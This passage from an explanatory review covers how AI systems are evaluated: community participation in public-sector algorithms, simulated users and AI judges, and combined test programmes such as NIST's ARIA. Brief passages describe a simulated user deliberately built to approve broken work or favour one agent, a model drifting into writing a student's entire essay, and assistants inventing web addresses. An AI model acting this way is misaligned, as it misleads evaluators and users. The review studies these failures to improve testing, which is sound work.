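Participants chose which conversations to report, so the 23% isn't a failure rate for students' use of ChatGPT. They may have left out dull successes, or failures they never noticed. Students also had less control in the pilot than the idea implies. They judged whether they had met their own goals, but the researchers wrote the form and sorted the failures into types. The pilot therefore doesn't show what a community would ask if it ran the tool itself.

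### Families who are missing from the record

MonitrLLM depends on users to submit their conversations with a system, but a parent reported to a child-welfare hotline has no conversation to submit. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk to a child when such a call comes in. County staff see the risk score and decide whether to investigate.

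In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues reported on workshops they held about algorithms of this kind. The 83 participants included families involved with child-welfare services, agency staff and people who provide services to families. Distrust of the existing system contributed greatly to participants' discomfort with algorithms. More accurate predictions wouldn't necessarily reassure a parent who expects the agency to use any score against her.

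*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) reports that families in those workshops also objected to treating poverty as a sign that a child is in danger. Pandey and Saxena looked for this objection in eight official documents about the Allegheny tool, dated from 2014 to 2024, and didn't find it.

In one document, the county calls community engagement "a priority" and counts six meetings about the project. Another lists the people the county consulted, including its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists an affected family as a participant. When people at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters said it used only data the county already had. Later evaluations covered the tool's accuracy and racial disparities, but not whether poverty should count as a risk.

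In what Pandey and Saxena call the legibility trap, an agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it decides what to record before anyone speaks. A question about data security fits on the form, but an objection to the whole tool doesn't and so goes unrecorded.

Someone may have raised the objection without recording it in these documents. Five of the eight date from before 2019, so their writers couldn't have read Brown and colleagues' findings. Two of Brown's co-authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped develop the Allegheny tool, so some of its designers did listen to families, though only after it was in use. The three later documents also leave out the objection, even though their writers could have read the findings.

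### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients before it tried out Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. When the city began work on the model in 2019, it hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications, and avoid the bias that had discredited earlier Dutch systems.

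Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, staff would check every flagged application before starting a full investigation.

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" a member, Anke van der Vliet, said in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop.

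The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections: that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find (the Council put fraud at about 3% of applications), and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate and continued the work.

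The next test showed how much depends on the choice of a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

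The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, since they were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. It was unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, since flags against them were more often wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, a model generally can't satisfy every such measure at once. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed how much weight past cases had in training until applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

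In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications and found that it was now biased in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out the right applications. Lighthouse published much more detail, based on analyses the city ran for it. But it also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications, and neither account of the accuracy is conclusive.

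According to both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023. By then it had cost roughly €500,000.

The pilot confirmed the Council's fear of bias, although nobody had predicted that the model would be biased against women and Dutch citizens. The other objections didn't depend on the pilot's results. Even a perfectly unbiased model would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of faulty applications. Whether that is proportionate is a political question, which testing for accuracy and bias can't settle.

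Some of the project's staff thought the city was wrong to end the pilot. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to that process. Van der Vliet replied that the Council had always said the existing system discriminated. Both points are reasons to measure the caseworkers as carefully as the model. The city did this before the pilot but couldn't do it during the pilot.

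### Fairness criteria from people without AI training

Amsterdam's officials chose which errors to equalise. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training made that kind of choice for a model that classifies loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants first described what fairness meant to them in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard fairness measures, and participants wrote their own criteria using software that tested the model against them.

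One participant wanted unskilled workers who would repay a loan to have the same chance of approval as other applicants who would repay. If the model approves 60 of 80 such workers (75%) and 180 of 200 other applicants who would repay (90%), the gap is 15 percentage points. Participants also set the largest gap they would tolerate, so this model would fail under a limit of 10 points and pass under a limit of 20. Most of the limits they chose were between 0 and 20%.

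The 18 people wrote 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard measure unchanged, eight combined several, and six were new measures of the model's results. The other 18 criteria were rules about how the model should reach its decisions, for example that credit history should count most.

Experts usually test for bias by legally protected characteristics, such as age or sex. But of the participants' 15 criteria that used a standard measure, 13 involved unprotected characteristics, such as a person's job. An audit limited to protected characteristics would have missed most of what they wanted to check.

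The most common kind of rule barred the model from using certain information. One participant ruled out gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Such a rule may not prevent unequal treatment. Amsterdam's Smart Check didn't use gender or nationality, but it still wrongly flagged some groups more than others, because other information can be correlated with both. A bank that followed only this kind of rule could likewise treat women worse without noticing, though participants may reasonably think it improper for a bank to consider gender, whatever the results. Eight of the 18 participants wrote criteria for both the process and the results.

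These participants were "affected" only in a loose sense. Luo and colleagues recruited them through a university, 12 had already had a loan approved, and nobody's credit depended on the model. People repeatedly denied loans might write different criteria. Participants also saw eight standard measures first, which may have influenced what they wrote, although the researchers told them these were only examples.

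### How much power participants have

Inviting people to help doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they say. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, described it as a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or "cure" them of their views. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people may get a hearing, but officials still decide. People share in the decision or make it themselves only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

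Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation. Amsterdam's Participation Council fits what Arnstein calls placation, since it had a formal right to advise the city, which was free to ignore the advice. Most participatory AI projects seem to be at these middle levels of participation. Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects only consulted people.

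*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 projects in which people had some documented influence. They most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in building the model. The catalogue can't show how common such influence is, because Mushkani left out projects without it and searched mainly in English and German.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate without giving them real influence. They also argued that machine learning already relies on much participation that nobody acknowledges or pays for, such as the everyday clicks that become training data.

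In Pandey and Saxena's study, Detroit is the clearest example of people speaking up without effect. The police had acquired facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents testified against it at several hearings, but the city council extended the contract in 2020. Tawana Petty, who had organised against the system for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". A law passed in 2021 requires a hearing and a vote before the police use new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police are allowed to define.

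In Oakland, California, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission can't veto a purchase. Its nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents they had asked for.

Pandey and Saxena conclude that participants need legal power from outside the agency before the first meeting. Their three American cases, chosen because they differ, can illustrate this rule but can't establish it. They write that a single case in which well-designed participation made a public AI system accountable without such power would refute their argument.

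Amsterdam comes close to being that counterexample, but it probably isn't one. The Participation Council had no veto, but the city changed the model and eventually dropped it. openresearch.amsterdam credits citizens with a "crucial role", and the Council's advice clearly changed the list of variables, but there is little evidence that it ended the project. The Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did, and Groot Wassink gave the bias in the pilot as his reason for stopping.

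In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. In its published decision, the city government reported that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and didn't mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A new advisory council has since replaced it. Under an amendment to the new council's rules, welfare clients or their representatives must hold at least six of up to twelve seats (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025).

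### Who speaks, and who does the work

Johnson and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and treated them as experts on their own lives. They don't claim that the eight participants represent Kerala, and so small a group can't. But a developer may well treat a rubric based on those eight people's opinions as the view of the whole state. Leaving out the criteria that participants disagreed about adds to this risk, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because what remains may be the dominant group's view. An evaluator could keep the disputed criteria and report them separately, so that a developer would learn, for example, that some blind people accept red tape on a guide cane and others don't.

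Organised representatives, such as members of a standing committee, gain experience and can follow a project for years, but they may come to differ from the people they represent. Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council for it to ever approve Smart Check. But people who have been through a welfare investigation know the harm a wrong flag can do, and their emotion may reflect this.

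Participation also takes work from people who may have little time or money to spare. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, or about £5, in India. Lower living costs explain only part of that gap. Students in the MonitrLLM pilot could win one of six $50 gift cards. Johnson and colleagues urge researchers to tell participants honestly what they can expect in return, which may be only a contribution to research.

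Defenders of modest consultation have good replies. Johnson and colleagues point out that a one-off workshop takes less of people's time than a years-long partnership. It can also catch mistakes that developers' goodwill would not prevent, such as the visual display on a braille notetaker. A defender could add that an unelected committee shouldn't be able to overrule an elected city council. That argument would be stronger in Amsterdam if the elected council had decided to test Smart Check. According to the Pulitzer Center, council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

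Consultation is also easier to defend when outsiders can see how the agency responded to the advice. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish dissent and demands that a system not be used, and to pay for independent reviewers. An agency could list every objection beside its reply, such as "age removed", "data use unchanged, for these reasons" or "request to stop refused". This wouldn't give anyone a veto, but a council member or a journalist could see which objections the agency had rejected.

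None of this is easy for the developer of a general-purpose model, who would have to consult thousands of communities about many kinds of content. Johnson and colleagues suggest having a model draft each rubric, asking a few community members to correct it, and holding full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. This would take much less work, and people would probably notice an absurd requirement like the visual display. They might find it harder to notice what a plausible draft had left out, such as the black disc on the drum.

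## Simulated users and AI judges in place of people

Interviews, workshops and trials with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use models instead. A simulated user is a model prompted to act as a user during a test. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and an evaluator can repeat the test whenever the system changes. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) add that simulation reduces the need for private data about real users and costs less than A/B tests.

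A model can replace a person by writing the user's messages, as τ-bench's simulated customer does, or by rating the conversation afterwards, as a customer would in a survey. Evaluators have to check the two uses separately, because a model that writes convincing messages may still give unrealistic ratings.

### People in the simulator's place

Zhou and colleagues, whose participants often disagreed with τ-bench's pass marks, recruited 451 American adults to play its customers. Three people did each of the 165 airline and retail tasks with the same GPT-5.2 agent. Afterwards they said whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. Then 31 models played the same customers with the same agent.

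The researchers summarised how closely each simulator resembled people in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcomes + ratings) / 6

The "People" column below shows how closely the three groups of participants matched one another:

| Part | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Length and politeness of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 |
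| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 |
| Reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| Ratings | Answers to the survey | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Index | | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.7 |

The first four parts are averages over several features. For each feature, the score is

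100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)

For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48.

The outcomes part is 100 × (1 − calibration error). To find the calibration error, the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels. At each level they took the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, then averaged the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The ratings part is 100 × (1 − the average gap between the model's and people's survey answers), with every answer converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

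DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, scored much lower. More capable models were reliably better simulators only among OpenAI's GPT models. A simulator can also do well on one part of the index and poorly on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's outcomes as closely as people matched one another's, but its index was only 60.3, partly because its style was so different from people's.

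The index compares averages, so it can miss differences between individuals. A simulator that says "please" in a random 15% of its messages would score well on politeness, even if some real customers always say it and others never do.

An AI judge, GPT-5, also screened the human conversations for careless role-play and inauthentic survey answers, and the researchers kept only those it passed. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If it tended to reject terse or eccentric people, the index understates the real gap between simulators and customers.

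### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated a user. When the agent made mistakes, people became curt or complained, while simulators tended to suggest politely that it try something else. In one task, a person playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier typed just a name and ZIP code when asked for them, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

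Simulated customers make the agent's job easier by supplying information before the agent asks for it. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An agent that is bad at asking for information may therefore look good in such a test.

A simulated customer who is harder to serve isn't necessarily more realistic, though. Four models trained specially to imitate people or users produced lower success rates than humans did, and Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models had trouble following the customer's brief.

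Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get frustrated. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

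### AI judges give kinder ratings

GPT-5.1 also filled in the survey for conversations that people had rated. Its ratings of whether the agent felt human-like, with the options "no", "partially" and "yes", averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

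Wang and colleagues found similar leniency in conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning a skill. They compared 2,124 conversations from 146 people to 1,856 from simulated users. The simulated users gave the assistant positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, while people did so in 25% and usually gave none.

The simulated users rated the practicality of the advice 1.997 out of 2 on average, while human annotators who read the same conversations rated it 1.82. This gap is the clearest sign that the simulated users were lenient, because both groups were judging the same conversations. People rated the advice in their own conversations 1.57, but that lower rating may also reflect their different tasks and assistants.

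People also reported more invented facts. They asked for specific things the assistant couldn't reliably provide, such as a weather forecast or the address of a website for learners. A simulated user who never asks for web addresses won't discover that the assistant makes them up.

τ-bench's pass-or-fail mark can't replace people's ratings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants rated passed and failed conversations almost identically on all eight aspects of quality. Some of the disagreement about success may have a simple explanation. If the airline's policy forbids a change and the agent explains this, the benchmark can correctly award a 1 while the customer correctly reports not getting what they wanted. Of the conversations that participants described this way, 81% received a 1.

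### Who the simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether the choice of simulator matters and whether simulators represent some people better than others. They first ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between tests could mistake that gap of almost 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

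They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers ran simulated conversations five times per task and picked three tasks for each number of successful runs, from zero to five.

Results for people aged 18 to 34, with the calibration error in percentage points:

| Group | Agent's success with people | Calibration error |
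|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was almost 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the groups may also differ in ways unrelated to dialect.

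The simulated runs appeared to understate the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks. The agent failed these tasks in all five simulated runs but succeeded with American users 30.8% of the time. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that completes a task one time in five will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so another set of simulated runs would probably have included some successes.

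This doesn't explain the differences between groups, since all of them did the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated results. Those results averaged 50% by design, which was nearly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its agent only with simulated users would not see that the agent served the second group worse.

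Simulation can also point developers to the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. They attributed 49% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, but only 24% of those with people. Human users were the main cause of failure in their conversations, for example because they misunderstood something or answered incompletely. A shop still has to fix such failures, because customers will keep misunderstanding and leaving things out.

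### Simulators trained on human behaviour

Most of these simulators are models trained to be helpful assistants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *OdysSim* that this training makes the models wordy, agreeable and alike, which are poor qualities in a simulated customer. They instead trained a small open model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets. It scored 93.2 on the User-Sim Index's measure of reactions to errors, almost the same as people's 93.5.

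The measure behind that result counts words of frustration, accusations and changes of plan anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The model used such language about as often as people did, but may not have used it at the right moments.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's MIMESIS, a newer user simulator, on human conversations, people's accounts of why they wrote what they did, and 13 awkward habits of real users, such as keeping their criteria to themselves, gradually changing what they want, and refusing to clarify. Without the ratings part, which they couldn't test, its index was 80.2, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5, 80.4 for the *OdysSim* model and 91.8 for people.

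MIMESIS came closest to people on outcomes, with a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.081 between groups of people. But it scored only 51.8 on style, far below people's 87.4.

Even the result on outcomes is uncertain. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82% to 84% with ordinary simulators. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people for the older GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, the better agent could explain some of the higher success rate with simulators. A simulator that brought the rate down to 63.6% might then be harder to serve than real people.

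Other researchers train simulators to sound human. *TRACER* (2026) reports that only 3.0% of its simulator's samples lacked human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences, compared with more than 90% of samples from some other models. But 27.2% of its simulator's samples still seemed too cooperative. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator for replies that are hard to tell from a real user's. In its comparisons, much larger general models such as GPT-5 tended to write long, heavily hedged replies that read like an assistant's.

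A simulator's high score is useful only if the test would detect a bad simulator. To check this, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into a simulator, one at a time, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring a particular agent. They then applied four existing sets of measures, adapted to their own data. Two sets detected six faults, one detected five, and the set adapted from the User-Sim Index study detected none.

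None of the four sets of measures detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, although the favouritism changed the agents' ranking. Some overall scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work. The researchers, several of whom work at Arena, then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. They designed it after seeing where the others failed, so its success on the same ten faults is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be.

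### ImpactBench

The customer-service tests simulate users to find out whether an agent completes a task, while MIT's ImpactBench simulates them to study how models might affect people's learning, health and relationships. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, draws 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes one behaviour and classes it as beneficial or harmful. For example, encouraging a student to reason through a problem is classed as beneficial, and writing the whole essay for them as harmful.

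For each of the 809 metrics, a model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on all of them produces 48,540 conversations. Another model plays the user and steers the conversation towards set moments, so that every tested model faces the same pressure. An AI judge then decides whether the behaviour measured by the metric occurred. A model passes if it shows a beneficial behaviour or avoids a harmful one.

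The ten models showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviours only 16.3% of the time. Some failures developed gradually, so a test with only one question and answer would have missed them. In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, one model first asks for a student's own ideas and later supplies a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

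*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, MIT Media Lab's technical documentation for the project, describes a simulated user with instructions to probe for failures. These percentages therefore don't measure how often harm occurs in everyday use. For example, a student who wants to learn may never push for a finished essay.

To check the AI judge, outside experts gave 297 ratings covering 18 of the 809 metrics. A majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667. This implies that they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so this check is more informative than those in which a judge that rejected everything would have done as well.

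But the experts often disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric, below the usual minimum of 0.667. The judge, run three times on the same conversations, gave the same verdict each time in only 82.5% of cases. A single verdict on a borderline conversation is therefore weak evidence, although averages over thousands of conversations are steadier.

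ImpactBench can show that one model writes essays for students under pressure more often than another. Because the students are simulated, it can't show how either model affects a real teenager's exam results or loneliness. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this limit, calling the metrics "behavioral proxies" and adding that a model that passes a test of supporting users' agency may not make anyone more autonomous.

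The classification of behaviours also relies on assumptions about what is good for people. ImpactBench counts terms of endearment as harmful in emotional conversations, and the models avoided them only 13.3% of the time. A lonely user might find them comforting, become dependent on them, or both. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to models with high or low scores and following them for several months.

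### Simulation as a first screen

For some tests, simulation is also the more ethical choice. Nobody should test an unproven chatbot on a suicidal teenager. A simulated teenager can expose a dangerous reply without harming anyone, and the developer can rerun the conversation after fixing the model. A dangerous reply is worth investigating even if the simulated user isn't very realistic, because the model did produce it. Finding no dangerous replies is weaker evidence, since real teenagers may behave in ways the simulator didn't try.

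Simulation can also narrow down a long list of candidate systems. For this, it has to rank the systems correctly but doesn't have to reproduce their success rates with people. If simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the best agent would still come first. But suppose agent A is good at asking for missing details and agent B is not. With simulated customers who volunteer everything, A might succeed 76% of the time and B 78%. With people, A might succeed 68% of the time and B 58%, so if the shop relied on the simulation, it would buy the worse agent.

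Neither customer-service study can show how often this happens, because people used only one agent in each. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used 351 real sessions to test whether six simulators reproduce a given ranking of agents. The simulator that reproduced the ranking best was not the one that most resembled real users. An evaluator may therefore need one simulator to rank agents and another to study how users behave.

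Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The evaluator should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Using several simulators can show whether a result depends on one model, but they may all be too polite in the same way. The human testers should also include groups that simulators represent badly, such as speakers of African American Vernacular English if many of the shop's customers speak it.

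## Combining the evidence in one evaluation

An evaluator can collect interviews, ratings, usage records and simulated conversations and still not know whether to release the system or what to change. The results may conflict, or show that something is wrong without showing why.

### Why results often change nothing

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) report interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, such as a medical speech system, a legal research tool and a writing assistant. Most combined several methods. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts, 13 used automated tests, and 12 began by vibe-testing the product themselves. The designer of the writing assistant ran the same prompt for different fictional characters, read the results aloud and scored them in a spreadsheet. Some people consulted leaderboards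 when choosing a model, but nobody ran a full benchmark suite on their product.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks suit language models, whose answers vary and often can't be marked right or wrong. Such checks do find problems with little effort, but developers' impressions can't replace those of users who differ from them. One team didn't notice that its chatbot sounded patronising until a young Black woman tried it.

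Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. The team with the patronising chatbot didn't know whether to change its instructions, its persona or the length of its answers. Scores are also hard to act on. A 4.6 out of 10 may be due to the prompt, the model, the documents the product retrieves, or some combination of these.

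Other teams had never agreed on what they would do about a bad result. One team measured "groundedness", the extent to which customers' documents support its product's answers. When a participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered. A better diagnosis wouldn't have helped that team, because it hadn't decided how to act on one.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation together with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure, and what it could adjust. They also recommend keeping a log of what worked and changing one thing at a time.

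Testing one change at a time can miss improvements that depend on each other. If a longer prompt and more retrieved documents help only together, a team that tests each change alone will reject both. Testing all four combinations would reveal the gain. The team also has to run each version many times, since the answers vary by chance. The researchers didn't test their advice, which they based partly on what participants said had worked.

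### A blind child and the people nearby

Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes a team that found measures it could act on. The team's system, PeopleLens, runs on smart glasses and uses sound to let a blind child know who is nearby and where they are. The team combined a leading model for locating people with a face-recognition model that had previously been more than 90% accurate. On realistic recordings, in which people didn't always face the camera, the combined system recognised only 10% of them.

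The team then used ten measures, two of which proved most valuable. One was the time between a person appearing in the picture and the child hearing their name. A child who hears the name quickly can be the first to say hello. The other was how often the system named the wrong person in three or more video frames in a row. Single-frame mistakes mattered less to the child because the system corrected them itself.

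Accuracy per frame would have hidden that difference. Suppose two versions each name the wrong person in 12 of 600 frames, so both are 98% accurate. One version's errors are all isolated, so it has no repeated errors, while the other's come in three runs of four frames, so the child may hear the wrong name three times.

Watching how users responded also changed which errors the team worried about. When the glasses missed someone because the camera was pointing at the person's chest, the child could fix this by looking up. But users were confused when the system named a person who had already left, so the team focused on those errors. Parents and teachers helped find odd behaviour by replaying recordings alongside the system's output.

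Microsoft doesn't report whether children started more conversations when they used PeopleLens. A child who quickly hears a person's name can greet them, but an evaluator would have to observe children with and without the glasses to find out whether they greet people more often.

### Three levels of testing at NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, tried to combine several kinds of evidence in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks claimed abilities, and the pilot used fixed prompts to do this. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

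Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Testers asked about television series without wanting spoilers, planned meals around their diets, or planned trips. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

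Annotators read 508 conversations, and human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) gives these example scores, from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk:

| | Travel | TV spoilers | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators' judgments | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – testers' own answers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
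| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column is a different application doing a different task, so the columns don't show which application is best. But within each column, the scores differ by level. The meal planner looked worst with fixed prompts and best in ordinary use. Its overall score is the highest (worst) of its three level scores, so it comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists only eight prompts.

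The television column shows how much information a combined score can leave out. Field testers reported no spoilers, so the risk score was 0. Yet the application scored 5.00 on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which would be the midpoint of the seven-point scales if NIST converted the answers in the simplest way. Perhaps the application avoided spoilers by withholding too much. A developer who saw only the combined score of 4.29 might make it more cautious, and so even less helpful.

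The pilot was also small. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method, reports that 19 field testers supplied user perceptions and warns against ranking models on the results. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest a more useful way to connect the levels, in which red-teaming identifies possible failures and field testing then shows how common they are in regular use.

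NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025, but NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, the programme's resource page, lists documents only for the pilot. NIST now seems to be focusing on helping others run such tests. In March 2026, NIST (2026) described ARIA as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems, and in September it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a related draft that was open for comment until 6 October, offers a four-stage method for designing a customised assessment.

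### Specifying the context before choosing measures

Reva Schwartz, who helped design ARIA, has since worked on an earlier stage of evaluation. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that an organisation describe where and how it will use a system before it chooses any measures.

The evaluators begin by listing the people involved, the steps of the work, and constraints such as deadlines. They ask those people what matters to them and turn the answers into defined constructs. Then they describe how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcomes people care about, and decide what evidence would show whether it does. They record all this, along with what remains uncertain, in a short document called the Context Brief.

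Their example is a railway that wants AI to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. Staff ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and the evaluators turn this question into the construct of productivity. They also suspect that busy recruiters will accept the top-ranked names without checking. A benchmark of the ranking model can't test this, so the evaluators need to record how often recruiters override the ranking and whether recruiters read the application before the AI's summary.

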